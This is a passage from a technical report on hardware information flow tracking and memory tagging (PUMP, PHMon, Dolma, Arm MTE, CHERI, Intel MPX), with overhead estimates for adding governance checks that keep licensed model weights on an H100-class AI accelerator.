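Most researchers now use information flow tracking to find leaks before manufacture. They add the shadow logic to a simulated design, taint an input such as a secret key, and test whether the taint reaches an output it shouldn't. They then fix the design and remove the shadow logic, so the finished chip has no extra gates. GLIFT's inventors did the same with a later tool, Star Logic. Researchers keep the tracking out of the finished chip because of its overhead. *LLM-IFT* (2025), which proposes another design-time method, describes gate-level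 tracking as impractical for large chips.

The tools have also moved from gates to larger units. *Register Transfer Level Information Flow Tracking for Provably Secure Hardware Design* (Ardeshiricham, Hu and colleagues) applies tracking directly to the code hardware designers write. *CellIFT* (Solt, Gras and Razavi, 2022) applies it to "cells", operations such as adding two numbers or choosing between them. CellIFT still uses one taint bit for every data bit. CIRCT, an open-source set of hardware compiler tools, now includes a version of CellIFT.

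Design-time checks can't establish with certainty what a chip will do in use. The number of possible states of a circuit grows exponentially with its inputs, so no test can cover them all. *SPARC* (2026) notes that static analysis scales poorly to large designs, while simulation guarantees nothing about paths that the tests don't exercise. Design-time checks also can't respond to later tampering or enforce rules about particular data, such as "these weights may not leave the chip after the licence expires".

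Engineers can still use this tracking to check the governance circuit itself. For example, they could test whether any software can influence the stored key that a chip uses to verify licences. Such checks would not increase the chip's area or power use.

### The largest designs so far

Tracking every bit of a modern processor is slow, even in simulation. The largest design that Fan and colleagues tested, an open-source processor core called Mega-BOOM, has 136,000 cells. Adding CellIFT increased the cell count by a factor of 5.8 and the simulation time by a factor of 144.

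Their own method, CEGAR-T, fits the shadow logic to one property at a time. In their tests, the property was that the data in the registers must not affect when instructions finish. CEGAR-T starts with the cautious rule everywhere and one taint bit per word. When a test produces a false alarm, it looks for a small set of cells that need more precise shadow logic, refines that logic, and tries again. In one core the team examined closely, nearly all of these cells were multiplexers, which select one of several inputs. The table gives averages over six cores, relative to the same core without tracking.

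| Shadow logic | Gates | Simulation time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One taint bit per data bit | 3.77 times | 35 times |
| One taint bit per word | 1.80 times | 6.2 times |
| Fitted to one property | 1.04 times | 1.8 times |

False alarms would be a problem if the fitted logic were left in a finished chip, even though it adds only 4% more gates. It raised up to two false alarms in 200,000 tests of 50 instructions each, or one per 5 million instructions. At that rate, a processor that runs a billion instructions a second would raise about 200 false alarms a second. In simulation, a slower method can recheck each alarm, but a finished chip would have to either block the operation or let it through.

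These designs are also far smaller than an AI accelerator. Even if Mega-BOOM's cells averaged a generous 1,000 transistors each, it would have 136 million, about a quarter as many as one H100 core. Fan and colleagues left out the main memory, and *HybriDIFT*, a project on tracking in memories, reports that instrumenting deep memories has a high overhead. According to *DejaVuzz* (2025), CellIFT still taints too much when taint passes through control flow.

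### An estimate for the H100

None of these teams put GLIFT into a GPU, so the figures below are rough calculations. About 72.5 billion of the H100's 80 billion transistors are outside its on-chip memory. The low estimate multiplies them by 3.77, the average increase in gates that Fan and colleagues found. The high estimate uses the 7.6-fold increase in area from Li and colleagues. Both estimates add a shadow copy of the on-chip memory. The last column applies Sapper's 4% to the logic and 3% to the memory.

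| | GLIFT, low | GLIFT, high | Sapper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added logic transistors | 200 billion | 480 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Added memory transistors | 6.6 billion | 6.6 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Size of the whole chip | 3.6 times | 7.1 times | 1.04 times |
| Extra HBM | 80 GB | 80 GB | 2.5 GB |
| Delay at g = 1.4 | 3.8 years | 5.8 years | 1.4 months |

The delay would be this long if the chipmaker kept the total number of transistors fixed and speed fell in proportion to the circuits it had to leave out. Power and memory traffic could make it longer. At the low estimate, an H100 with every bit tracked would need about 290 billion transistors, most of them for shadow logic. Manufacturers can already make a chip that large, since Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion.

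An AI developer would gain little for that overhead. Each number in a matrix product depends on a whole row of one matrix and a whole column of the other, so protected weights would taint nearly everything the model computes from them. One tag for the whole matrix would convey almost the same information. Sapper's coarser tags therefore lose little, although its 4% figure comes from a single small processor and could be quite different on a GPU.

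## Checking a rule for every word: the PUMP processor

A chip can also attach one tag to each 64-bit word and check a rule whenever an instruction uses the word. The most thoroughly measured general design of this kind is the Programmable Unit for Metadata Processing, or PUMP, which Dhawan, Vasilakis and colleagues introduced in *PUMP* (2014). Dhawan, Hriţcu and colleagues reduced its overhead and measured it in more detail in *Architectural Support for Software-Defined Metadata Processing* (2015). PUMP followed SAFE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to design a secure computer with tagged words.

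Sapper builds its tracking rules into the gates, while PUMP keeps its policy in software and uses hardware only to store answers the software has already worked out. A regulator could therefore change PUMP's rules after the chip leaves the factory, but the software needs protection because it can be rewritten.

### How PUMP checks one instruction

Every word in PUMP's registers, caches and main memory has a 64-bit tag. The hardware does not interpret the tag. A simple policy can store a few bits of information in the tag itself, while a complicated one can use the tag as the memory address of a list of any length.

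For each instruction, PUMP collects up to five tags: those on the program counter, the instruction, its two operands, and the memory word it reads or overwrites. These tags and an 8-bit code for the type of instruction form a 328-bit key. PUMP looks up this key in a rule cache, a small memory of recently used rules. If the key is there, the instruction may go ahead, and the cache returns a new tag for the program counter and one for the result. The lookup has its own pipeline stage and takes one clock tick, so it doesn't delay the program.

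If the key isn't in the cache, the processor switches to a protected mode and runs software called the miss handler, which holds the full policy. If the policy permits the instruction, the handler works out the new tags, adds the rule to the cache and runs the instruction again. If the policy forbids it, the handler usually stops the program. The handler never adds a forbidden combination to the cache, so every forbidden instruction causes a miss. Ordinary programs can't change tags, add rules or access the handler's data.

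The program counter's tag lets a rule depend on what the program did just before. For example, attackers often hijack a program by changing the address a function returns to. A policy can prevent this by having every return instruction set the program counter's tag to "check". The next instruction may then run only if its tag marks it as a valid place to return to.

### Following protected weights through an addition

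Suppose a chip must not send anything computed from a licensed model's weights to the network. Each weight has the tag {weights}, and each number that the user supplies has the tag {user}. Under PUMP's taint-tracking policy, the result of an addition gets every label found on the operands or the instruction. When a program adds a weight to a user's number, the rule looks like this:

| Part of the rule | Value |
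| --- | --- |
| Type of instruction | Add |
| Program counter's tag | Empty |
| Instruction's tag | Empty |
| Operands' tags | {weights} and {user} |
| Memory word's tag | Ignored, because an addition doesn't use memory |
| New program counter tag | Empty |
| Result's tag | {weights, user} |

The first such addition causes a miss. The handler combines the two sets and checks whether the combination already has a tag, since two tags for the same set would need separate rules. This took about 500 clock ticks on average in the unoptimised design. The rule is then in the cache, so later additions with the same tags are not delayed.

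Now suppose the program tries to copy the sum to the network card's buffer, whose words have the tag {network}. The handler finds "weights" in the sum's tag and stops the program.

The rule cache works well only if programs keep using the same combinations of tags. In Dhawan and colleagues' 2014 experiments, each code library and input file had its own label, which gave 33 to 35 labels for code alone. 34 labels can form 17 billion sets, but no program produced more than 159 tags or needed more than 7,960 rules.

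This policy misses some of the leaks that gate-level tracking catches, such as what a program reveals by branching on a protected number. A stricter policy could record the branch in the program counter's tag, but Dhawan and colleagues left such policies to future work. PUMP also makes its check late in the pipeline. ElAtali, Jekel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions* that by then a memory access may already have changed a cache's contents, which another program could detect by timing its own accesses.

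### What the simulations found

Dhawan and colleagues simulated a simple single-core 64-bit processor with a 1 GHz clock, separate 64 KB instruction and data caches, and a 512 KB second-level cache. They ran demanding programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark collection, and measured 500 million instructions of each after a warm-up of a billion. They tested four policies, separately and together. The last column shows the average time the unoptimised miss handler took.

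| Policy | What it enforces | Clock ticks per miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code and data separation | A program can't run data as code or overwrite its code | 30 |
| Memory safety | A pointer works only for the block of memory it was created for | 60 |
| Control-flow integrity | Indirect jumps and returns go only where the original program allows | 85 |
| Taint tracking | Each word's tag lists the libraries and inputs that affected it | 500 |
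| All four together | | 800 |

With all four policies active, the overheads were:

| Quantity | Unoptimised design | Optimised design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run time, average | 50% | 8% |
| Run time, worst program | 780% | about 80% |
| Energy, average | about 220% | about 60% |
| Highest power of any program | 76% | 10% |
| Area of on-chip memory | 190% | 110% |

In the optimised design, only two programs took over 10% longer. Both allocate memory constantly, and the memory-safety policy gives every new block a new tag, which needs new rules. An AI model that loads its weights once and reuses them should cause fewer misses of this kind.

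Average energy rose much more than the highest power because the programs with the largest increases in energy had used little power before. The highest power came from lbm, a fluid simulation that moves a lot of data to and from main memory. It used 20% more energy and took 9% longer, so its power rose by 10%. A chip already at its power limit couldn't draw that extra 10%, so lbm would take about 20% longer. For data-centre accelerators, that figure is probably a better guide than the average slowdown of 8%.

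### How the optimisations reduced the overhead

The unoptimised design transferred a 64-bit tag with every 64-bit word, which doubled the traffic to main memory. But neighbouring words usually have the same tag. In one compiler, a block of eight words had an average of 1.14 different tags. The optimised design therefore transfers each different tag once, plus a 4-bit number for each word identifying its tag. If all eight words have the same tag, PUMP moves 76 bytes instead of 128. This compression reduced the extra energy per transfer from 110% to 15%, but it saves no memory capacity, because PUMP still reserves 128 bytes for every 64 bytes of data.

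For most programs, shortening the tags saved the most energy. The two first-level caches together hold 16,384 words, so 14 bits are enough to number every tag in them. In practice, 10 bits were enough for these caches and 14 for the second-level cache. Shorter tags reduced the key for the fastest rule cache from 328 bits to 58, the cache's area from 0.683 to 0.095 square millimetres, and the energy of a lookup from 51 to 15 picojoules. They also left more room for data in the first-level caches, where long tags had taken up half the space. But PUMP then needs tables to translate between long and short tags, and it has to empty some caches when it runs out of short tags.

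Many instructions follow the same rules. Taint tracking, for example, treats addition and subtraction alike. The optimised design therefore sorts more than 300 instruction types into 14 groups. This grouping reduced the number of rules by a factor of 1.5 on average, and a 1,024-entry rule cache with it had fewer misses than a 4,096-entry cache without it.

Two further caches speed up the miss handler when several policies are active. One stores recent answers from each policy, and the other finds the existing tag for a combination of results. Together they reduced the average time to handle a miss from 800 clock ticks to 80. Before the optimisations, the worst program missed once every 200 instructions and each miss took 800 ticks, adding 4 ticks per instruction. With all the optimisations, it missed once every 400 instructions and each miss took 140 ticks, adding 0.35 ticks per instruction.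 Adding another policy to the memory-safety policy then increased the run time of most programs by less than 1%.

### What the 110% is a percentage of

PUMP increased the area of the processor's on-chip memory (its registers, caches and address-translation buffer) by 110%, from 1.485 to 3.120 square millimetres on a 32-nanometre process. This percentage is not relative to the area of the whole processor, and it doesn't include main memory.

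| Addition | Area, mm² | Share of the original on-chip memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tags in the registers and caches | 0.08 | 5% |
| Rule caches | 0.38 | 26% |
| Tables that translate between long and short tags | 0.69 | 46% |
| Caches for combined policies | 0.48 | 33% |
| Total | 1.64 | 110% |

Only 5 of the 110 percentage points come from the tags. The other 105 come from blocks that a chip would need once per checker, whatever the size of its data caches. The overhead on a large chip therefore depends mainly on how many checkers it needs, and multiplying 110% by the H100's on-chip memory would be a mistake.

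Almost all of the circuitry that PUMP adds is storage. Judging by the area of its second-level cache, the added blocks contain about 32 million transistors, while a circuit that compares two 328-bit keys needs only about 5,000. Other designs also add much more storage than logic. *A Brief Review on Some Architectures Providing Support for DIFT* (Jahanshahi, 2019) lists a processor with one taint bit per byte, whose tags added 12.5% to the memory and only 0.83% to the logic.

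Dhawan and colleagues calculated area and energy with a model of memories. They left out the logic because memories use most of the area and energy in a simple processor, so the PUMP experiment isn't independent evidence that the logic is small. The figures also omit the wiring, because they did not synthesise the design or make a test chip.

### Cheaper monitors and a commercial design

*PHMon* (Delshadtehrani, Canakci and colleagues, 2020) is a programmable monitor that sits beside the processor and uses no tags. For every completed instruction, the processor sends the monitor the instruction, its address, the next instruction's address, and any memory address and data involved. The monitor compares these with patterns the user has programmed. When a pattern matches, the monitor carries out a short list of actions, such as simple arithmetic, a memory access or an interrupt that stops the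 program.

PHMon's overhead is much lower than PUMP's, and the evidence for it is stronger. Delshadtehrani and colleagues ran Linux on an FPGA prototype and also synthesised the design for a 45-nanometre process. With two pattern-matching units, the monitor added 13.5% to the area of a small processor core and 5% to its power, and programs took 0.9% longer on average when it checked that functions returned to the right place. With six units, it added 19.9% to the area and 10.4% to the power.

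PHMon can enforce a simple form of the rule about protected weights. The team programmed it to raise an interrupt if any code outside three approved functions read part of a server's private key. With this rule, PHMon stopped Heartbleed, a well-known attack that tricks a server into sending out the contents of its memory. But PHMon monitors an address and doesn't track the data, so if an approved function copies the key elsewhere, the rule doesn't protect the copy. Wu (2024) describes a monitor based on PHMon that also tracks how data moves between instructions, to help find software bugs. Its area overhead is 33.8%, and programs take 8.7% longer.

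A separate coprocessor can also track tags without any change to the main processor. *A small and adaptive coprocessor for information flow tracking in ARM SoCs* (Abdul Wahab, Cotret and colleagues, 2018) describes one connected to the debugging output of an ordinary Arm processor. The coprocessor increased area by less than 1% and power by 16.2%. The debugging output only shows which branches the program took, so a modified compiler has to supply the rest by analysing the program and adding instructions to it. An owner could therefore evade a governance rule by using a different compiler.

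Dover Microsystems has marketed CoreGuard, a design similar to PUMP, for embedded devices such as cars, medical equipment and industrial controllers. According to a company profile on Brandfetch, CoreGuard monitors every instruction and halts any that breaks a set of security, safety or privacy rules. This promotional description is evidence that a company saw a market for such checks, but not that they are cheap or that any mass-produced chip includes them.

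### Tags in matrix accelerators

If only the main processor tracks tags, a program can remove them by sending data through an accelerator. *Securing Accelerators with Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (2019) demonstrates this with an attack on a system where everything except the accelerator supported tags. The attack failed once a "shell" around the accelerator passed tags from its inputs to its outputs. The shell barely slowed the accelerator because the tags travelled in parallel with the data.

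Matrix arithmetic doesn't fit PUMP's rule format. A rule has room for the tags of two operands and one memory word, but a matrix unit operates on whole tiles. A 16-by-16 tile of 16-bit numbers fills 64 words. Multiplying two tiles and adding a third would involve 192 tags, which the hardware would have to combine before it could look up a rule.

ElAtali and colleagues solved this problem by giving each row of a matrix one tag. Their design, Dolma, extends an open-source matrix accelerator called Gemmini. Dolma works out the tag of each output row before the numbers enter the multipliers, then sends the tag through a separate queue that takes as many clock ticks as the multipliers. The multipliers need no extra logic, so the extra hardware takes up a smaller share of the accelerator as the number of multipliers grows.

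On an FPGA, the largest version, with 32 by 32 multipliers, took 4.4% longer to run an image-recognition model, used 16.7% more of the FPGA's resources and drew 16.5% more power. ElAtali and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to fetching the tags from main memory, which holds an 8-bit tag for every 64-bit word.

Dolma's rule is much simpler than PUMP's. An output row gets the tag of its tagged inputs, and the accelerator stops if two inputs have different tags. A cloud provider can therefore run untagged weights on a customer's tagged data. But the accelerator couldn't protect both the weights and the data under separate tags, because it would stop instead of multiplying them. Protecting both would require a rule for combining tags, such as the one in PUMP's taint-tracking policy.

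Tags can be even further apart. *PAGURUS* (2019) reports that a few tags in an accelerator's input and output were often enough to reduce leaks significantly. The number needed depended on the order in which the accelerator read its data, and accelerators that quickly read their whole input needed the fewest.

None of these experiments used a GPU. ElAtali and colleagues note that GPUs run general programs with branches, so row-by-row tagging may not work as well on them.

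### An estimate for the H100

The H100 issues each instruction to a group of 32 threads, so it could check tags for each thread separately or once for the whole group. Each core can issue up to four such instructions per clock tick, and the full die has 144 cores. Separate checks would therefore need up to 18,432 rule lookups per tick, compared with up to 576 if each group shared a tag. A shared tag would cover 128 bytes, or one 32-bit number from each thread.

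The estimates below include a separate copy of PUMP's fastest rule cache, about 2 million transistors, for every lookup. They count the other added blocks, about 30 million transistors, once per core. The traffic figure for separate tags assumes that eight neighbouring words have the same tag.

| | A tag for every 64-bit word | A tag for every 128 bytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tags in on-chip memory | 1.2 billion transistors | 0.1 billion |
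| Rule caches and related blocks | 41 billion | 5.5 billion |
| Transistor overhead | 53% | 7% |
| Extra HBM | 80 GB | 5 GB |
| Extra memory traffic | 19% | 6% |
| Delay at g = 1.4, from transistors | 15 months | 2.4 months |
| Delay at g = 1.4, from memory traffic | 6 months | 2.2 months |

The extra transistors slow programs limited by arithmetic, if the chipmaker keeps the total number of transistors fixed, and the extra traffic slows programs limited by memory. Both delays could be worse in practice. Memory that delivers data only in 32-byte pieces would have to move 96 bytes instead of PUMP's 76, so word-level tags would increase traffic by 50% rather than 19%. Stores could add more traffic, because a rule may depend on the tag of the word about to be overwritten, which the hardware has to read first.

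Sharing tags also saves power. At 15 picojoules per lookup and about 1.8 billion ticks a second, a separate lookup for every thread running on the H100's 132 working cores would draw roughly 460 of its 700 watts. Sharing one lookup among 32 threads would cut this to about 14 watts. A newer manufacturing process would reduce both numbers.

Misses could slow a GPU much more than they slowed PUMP's single core, because all 32 threads in a group have to wait if one of them needs the miss handler. If each thread missed once in 400 instructions, independently of the others, about 8% of the group's instructions would cause a miss. At 140 ticks each, these misses would add about 11 ticks per instruction. Threads that work on neighbouring data usually have the same tags and would miss together, so the real figure should be lower. A GPU could also work on other threads during a miss if the handler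 ran on a separate processor.

Most of PUMP's extra circuitry supports an unlimited number of tags, which a rule about AI models may not need. Suppose a policy has only four labels: public data, protected weights, user data, and a mixture of weights and user data. An instruction with three inputs then has 64 combinations of labels. With PUMP's 14 groups of instructions, the complete policy fits into a table with 896 entries. Each entry needs one bit for "allowed" and two for the result's label, so the table takes about 16,000 transistors. The 576 copies would add about 9 million transistors, or 0.01% of the H100. No lookup could miss, and a regulator could still change the policy by rewriting the table. The labels would take 2 bits for every 128 bytes, or about 160 MB of the H100's 80 GB of memory.

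## Tag bits in manufactured processors: Arm memory tagging and CHERI

PUMP exists only in simulation, but customers already use processors that check a much smaller tag on memory accesses. Arm added its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) to its processor architecture in 2018, and MTE is now in phones, laptops and servers. CHERI, a research design that protects pointers, runs on a limited series of Arm test boards. Instead of PUMP's rewritable policies, each has one fixed rule in hardware about which pointers may reach which memory, so it needs no rule cache or miss handler.

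### How Arm's memory tagging catches an error

MTE is designed to catch two common programming errors: writing past the end of a block of memory, and using a block after the program has released it. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (Kaushik, Madhav and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Chromium project traced over 70% of its serious security bugs since 2015 to errors like these.

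Arm memory tagging gives every 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag, which increases the memory needed by 3.1%. Every pointer also has a 4-bit tag, stored in upper bits that the address doesn't use. The processor compares the two tags whenever a program reads or writes through the pointer.

Suppose a program requests two 32-byte buffers and gets neighbouring blocks of memory. The allocator, the software that hands out memory, gives the first buffer tag 4 and the second tag 1, and puts each buffer's tag in its pointer. The program then tries to copy 40 bytes into the first buffer. The first 32 bytes go to memory whose tag matches the pointer's. The 33rd byte would fall in the second buffer, where the tags don't match, so the processor stops the write. The comparison itself takes only about 60 transistors.

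MTE tags memory in 16-byte blocks, so it misses some small overflows. A 20-byte buffer occupies two blocks, so a program can write up to 12 bytes past its end without a tag mismatch. MTE also can't distinguish between two fields inside the same buffer.

If the allocator always gives neighbouring buffers different tags, MTE catches every overflow from one into the next. It catches other errors only with some probability. For example, if a program uses an old pointer to memory that the allocator has since reused under a random tag, the tags match by chance 1 time in 16, and MTE misses the error. In a Microsoft analysis that Kaushik and colleagues cite, about 13% of reported flaws were overflows into neighbouring memory, while about 53% were of kinds that MTE catches with a probability of only 15 in 16.

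Those odds are good enough to deter spies and criminals. In *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack that usually crashes its target is worth far less because the crash alerts the victim and the software's maker. But if the owner of an AI chip attacks its governance software, there is no victim to alert. The owner could restart the software after every crash and would guess a random tag after 16 attempts on average.

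### What the checks cost on real processors

MTE can handle a mismatch in three ways. In synchronous mode, the processor stops the access before it takes effect. In asynchronous mode, the access goes ahead and the processor sets a flag, which the operating system reads the next time the program makes a system call. The third mode checks reads synchronously and writes asynchronously. A rule that has to block an access needs synchronous mode. Asynchronous mode could still stop a program from sending data out through the operating system, but not from passing it to another program through shared memory.

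Noh and colleagues, some of whom work for Google or the server-chip company Ampere, measured MTE on phones, a laptop and a server. They ran 12 programs from SPEC CPU2006, the benchmark collection that Dhawan and colleagues also used for PUMP. The table gives the extra run time on Google's Pixel 8 phone, which has three types of core, and on Ampere's AmpereOne server processor, which offers only synchronous mode.

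| Core | Synchronous, average | Synchronous, worst program | Asynchronous, average | Asynchronous, worst program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel 8, fastest | 56% | 564% | 8% | 21% |
| Pixel 8, middle | 23% | 83% | 18% | 82% |
| Pixel 8, smallest | 14% | 32% | 8% | 22% |
| AmpereOne | 10% | 43% | – | – |

On the newer SPEC CPU2017 programs, run one copy at a time, AmpereOne's average fell to 3% and its worst case to 14%.

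The same programs slow down more on a fully loaded server. Kaushik and colleagues, who work for Ampere, kept all 192 cores busy and found that synchronous checks reduced the average speed by 7.6% and the speed of a compiler benchmark by 30%. The checks had much less effect on typical data-centre software. Three database and caching programs showed no measurable change, a fourth slowed by 3.6%, and video conversion slowed by 5.1%. A web server became 2.2% faster because the tag check happened to fetch data early.

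Ampere's engineers also found that turning on MTE in the hardware can slow programs that don't use it. AmpereOne stores tags in memory bits that normally hold error-correction data, so a core that overwrites a block of data must first read the old tag to keep it. This reduced the average speed on SPEC CPU2017 by 1.6% and the speed of one type of video conversion by 5.7%. A cloud company that turned on a similar governance feature for a few customers might therefore slow the work of everyone else on the same chip.

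### Where the slowdowns come from

Most of the large slowdowns come from particular design choices. On the fastest Pixel core, for example, synchronous mode makes every write wait until the processor has checked the previous one. Noh and colleagues confirmed this with a short loop that writes to memory repeatedly. The loop ran 7.4 times slower with MTE on, and 6.2 times slower with MTE off and an added instruction that forces writes to wait for each other. The program that took 564% longer on this core took 1% longer on the middle core, which handles writes differently.

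The middle core has another bottleneck. It seems to have too little space to track unfinished tag checks, so programs that often read from main memory stall even in asynchronous mode.

When a program reads a value it has just written, the core can pass the value on directly without waiting for the cache. In AmpereOne's worst case, tags sometimes interfered with this shortcut. With the shortcut turned off in both the tagged and untagged runs, the average overhead fell from 10% to 5%. Ampere confirmed the fault and said it had fixed the problem in its next processor.

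Software causes much of the remaining overhead. The allocator has to write tags every time it allocates memory, so programs that constantly allocate small objects slow down the most. The standard allocator also tags a whole region immediately, even if the program never uses most of it. On AmpereOne, Noh and colleagues traced a 40% slowdown in one caching program to Linux, which triggered tag checks on its own untagged memory. Their patch reduced the slowdown to under 5%. As with PUMP, an AI model that loads its weights once should avoid most of this overhead.

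Before chips with MTE existed, researchers estimated its overhead by imitating it on older processors, with ordinary instructions in place of tag operations. These estimates were poor. Noh and colleagues compared two of the methods with real hardware. One predicted almost no slowdown for any program, while the other predicted that a program would take over 3.5 times as long on a core where the actual overhead was negligible. A third group tested real hardware and reported that MTE made isolated programs up to 1.34 times as fast, but a software bug had left most of the memory unchecked. In one program, only 16 of 784 pages had working tags. Estimates for unbuilt governance circuits could be just as wrong, in either direction.

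### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple added memory tagging to the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025 and turned it on by default. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, it protects the operating system's kernel and more than 70 other processes, always in synchronous mode. Apple rejected asynchronous mode because it gives an attacker time to act before the system responds.

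Apple uses software to reduce the number of tag checks. Its allocators put different types of object on different 16 KB pages of memory, which already stops many attacks. Tags then protect only the smaller objects that share a page. Apple's engineers predicted how many tag checks this would require and designed the chip to handle that number.

Under Arm's original rules, the hardware doesn't check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker could target that memory. Apple worked with Arm on an enhanced version of the rules that closes this gap. Apple also designed its processors so that a tag's value can't affect instructions that run speculatively, before the processor knows whether it needs them. On Pixel phones, researchers had used timing differences in such instructions to discover tags.

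Apple says it devoted more chip resources to memory tagging than to any earlier security feature, including processor area, processor speed and memory for tags. It gives no figures for these and describes the effect on performance only as minimal. Apple's own staff also ran the security tests, in which they failed to rebuild earlier attacks.

Noh and colleagues have since tested the M5, an Apple laptop chip with the same feature. With synchronous checks, SPEC CPU2017 programs took 2% longer on average and 12% longer at worst. In a further test, a compiler benchmark took 29% longer, or 8% longer when the allocator left blocks larger than 32 KB untagged. The team calls these results preliminary. It used its own allocator, which tagged everything, so Apple's software may have a lower overhead.

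### How CHERI prevents forged pointers

CHERI replaces MTE's guessable tags with pointers that a program can't forge. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International have been developing it for over a decade. A CHERI pointer, called a capability, uses 128 bits to hold an address, the range of addresses it may reach, and its permissions, such as reading, writing or running code. A 129th bit marks the capability as genuine. Memory needs one such bit for every 16 bytes, which adds 0.8%.

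When a program reads through a capability, the processor checks that:

- the hidden bit is set
- the capability isn't sealed, meaning locked against direct use
- the permissions include reading
- the whole access lies within the bounds

The processor blocks the access if any check fails.

Three features protect the hidden bit, as CHERI's developers explain on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security researchers' blog. No program can address the bit directly. Any ordinary write to the 16 bytes clears it. The instructions that derive one capability from another can shrink the bounds or remove permissions, but cannot widen the bounds or add permissions.

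Suppose a program has a capability for 1,000 bytes and gives a software library a smaller one that can only read bytes 100 to 199. The library may know which 128 bits would give access to all 1,000 bytes. It can write those bits to memory as ordinary numbers, but the write clears the hidden bit, so the processor won't use them as a pointer. The protection doesn't depend on a secret, so repeated attempts don't help.

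The developers proved, with a computer checking the proof, that on Morello, Arm's CHERI processor, no sequence of ordinary instructions can increase a program's access. The proof covers a 62,000-line specification of the processor's instructions and took about 24 person-months, after a similar amount of preparation. In doing the proof, they found three flaws in the specification that would have broken the guarantee, and Arm fixed them before manufacture.

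The proof covers the instructions but not the circuits that carry them out or leaks through timing. It assumes that no external debugger is active, that the privileged instructions for creating capabilities are off, and that the address-translation tables don't change.

CHERI also leaves some memory errors to software. Its hardware doesn't directly stop a program from using memory it has released (Microsoft, *an armful of cheris*, 2022), so the system software has to find and cancel the old capabilities.

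### What Morello's slowdowns show

Morello has four cores that run at 2.5 GHz, which Arm adapted from its Neoverse N1 server core. Its developers ran the SPECint 2006 programs with capabilities for all pointers, then removed the prototype's known limitations one at a time. CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial results*, from the Cambridge and SRI project's website, gives the average extra run time:

| Version | Extra run time |
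| --- | --- |
| Original design | 28.0% |
| With software that avoids jumps the processor predicts badly | 15.0% |
| With a fix for a slow check that depends on the data | 7.4% |
| With more space for pending writes | 5.7% |

The developers therefore attribute about four-fifths of the 28% to the prototype. Arm had fitted CHERI to an existing core whose branch predictor and write queues weren't designed for wide pointers. But the last two rows come from modified versions that the team ran on FPGAs, and no manufactured chip has those changes. CTSRD-CHERI warns that first-generation hardware and immature compilers make it hard to predict how fast later chips would be. At a chip conference, Arm's Grisenthwaite (2022) put the usual overhead at 0 to 5%, with more for programs that use many pointers.

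The remaining overhead comes partly from CHERI's pointers, which are twice as large as ordinary ones. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) tested a list of pointers on Morello, and half as many entries fitted into the same space. Copying plain data had no notable overhead. In *Secure Rewind and Discard on ARM Morello* (2024), a web server lost only 0.78% of its throughput to CHERI's pointers. Neural-network weights contain no pointers, so most of an AI accelerator's data would stay the same size.

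*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes CHERIoT, a version of CHERI that Microsoft Research designed for microcontrollers with little memory and chip area. The Sonata development board is based on CHERIoT, according to *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025). There is less evidence about CHERI's effect on area than about its effect on speed. *Mon CHÉRI* (2024) added a check for uninitialised memory to a small CHERI core on an FPGA. The check increased the core's area by 2%, but that figure excludes CHERI itself. CHERI and the check together slowed programs by 7%.

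Researchers still can't easily explore how a better CHERI processor would perform. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, say CHERI's effect on performance is understudied because no simulator modelled the inside of a CHERI processor in enough detail. They have released one that does, and it can run a full operating system.

### How tag caches reduce memory traffic

Standard memory chips have no spare bit for every 16 bytes, so a CHERI processor can keep its tag bits in a table in ordinary memory. Without further measures, every read of main memory would need a second read for the tag. In *Efficient Tagged Memory*, Joannou, Woodruff and colleagues reduced these extra reads with a small tags-only cache beside the memory controller.

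A tag cache works well because tags are tiny. With one bit for every 16 bytes, a single 64-byte read from the tag table brings in the tags for 8 KB of data. If the program uses nearby data, the tags are already on the chip. Joannou and colleagues simulated a four-core processor with an 8 MB data cache, a 256 KB tag cache and one tag bit for every 64-bit word. Tags added 0.5% to memory traffic for a video program and 3.7% for a JavaScript program, which they chose as a difficult case because its memory accesses are scattered. The size of the tag cache matters a great deal, as an earlier design with a 1 KB tag cache increased memory accesses by between 38% and 373%.

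Compressing the table reduces the traffic further. Joannou and colleagues added a second, much smaller table, in which each bit covers a group of 512 tag bits. If that bit is 0, all 512 tag bits are 0 and the controller doesn't need to read them. In CHERI, a 64-byte read from the small table can establish that 4 MB of data contains no capabilities.

This brought the extra traffic below 1% for most applications. On an FPGA, the extra traffic fell to almost zero for a set of small C programs and by at least half for the difficult JavaScript programs. Joannou and colleagues estimate that a 32 KB tag cache would take up about 0.1 square millimetres on a 14-nanometre chip. Managing the compressed table took 15.4% more of the FPGA's logic than managing a simple one, though the figure might differ on a custom chip.

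Compressing CHERI's tags works because most data contains no pointers, and large arrays of weights would be an ideal case. MTE's tags don't benefit in the same way, because a tagged buffer usually has a tag other than 0. Larger tags also cause more memory traffic. In Hardbound, an earlier design, the slowdown from extra memory accesses grew by about 250% when tags went from one bit to four.

### Why Intel withdrew its bounds checks

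Like CHERI, Intel's Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) compared an address with the lowest and highest addresses that the pointer was allowed to reach, but the way MPX stored these bounds made the check impractical. Intel kept pointers at 64 bits and put the bounds in separate tables, which needed 32 bytes for every 8 bytes of memory that could hold a pointer, a fixed overhead of 400% according to Joannou and colleagues. When a program loaded a pointer from memory, it also had to find and load the bounds. A CHERI processor gets the pointer and its bounds in a single read, and uses the additional space only for actual pointers.

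Kaushik and colleagues say that MPX saw limited use because it slowed programs, used memory and required some code to be rewritten. Intel eventually abandoned it, and Demicco, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Tagging for RISC-V Binaries*, cite it as an example of how expensive hardware design errors are to fix. MPX kept the old pointer format, which made it easier than CHERI to combine with existing software. Kaushik and colleagues add that an early form of memory tagging on SPARC servers saw little use for similar reasons. In late 2025, Intel announced ChkTag, another memory-safety extension for x86 processors.

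### Why governance software needs isolation

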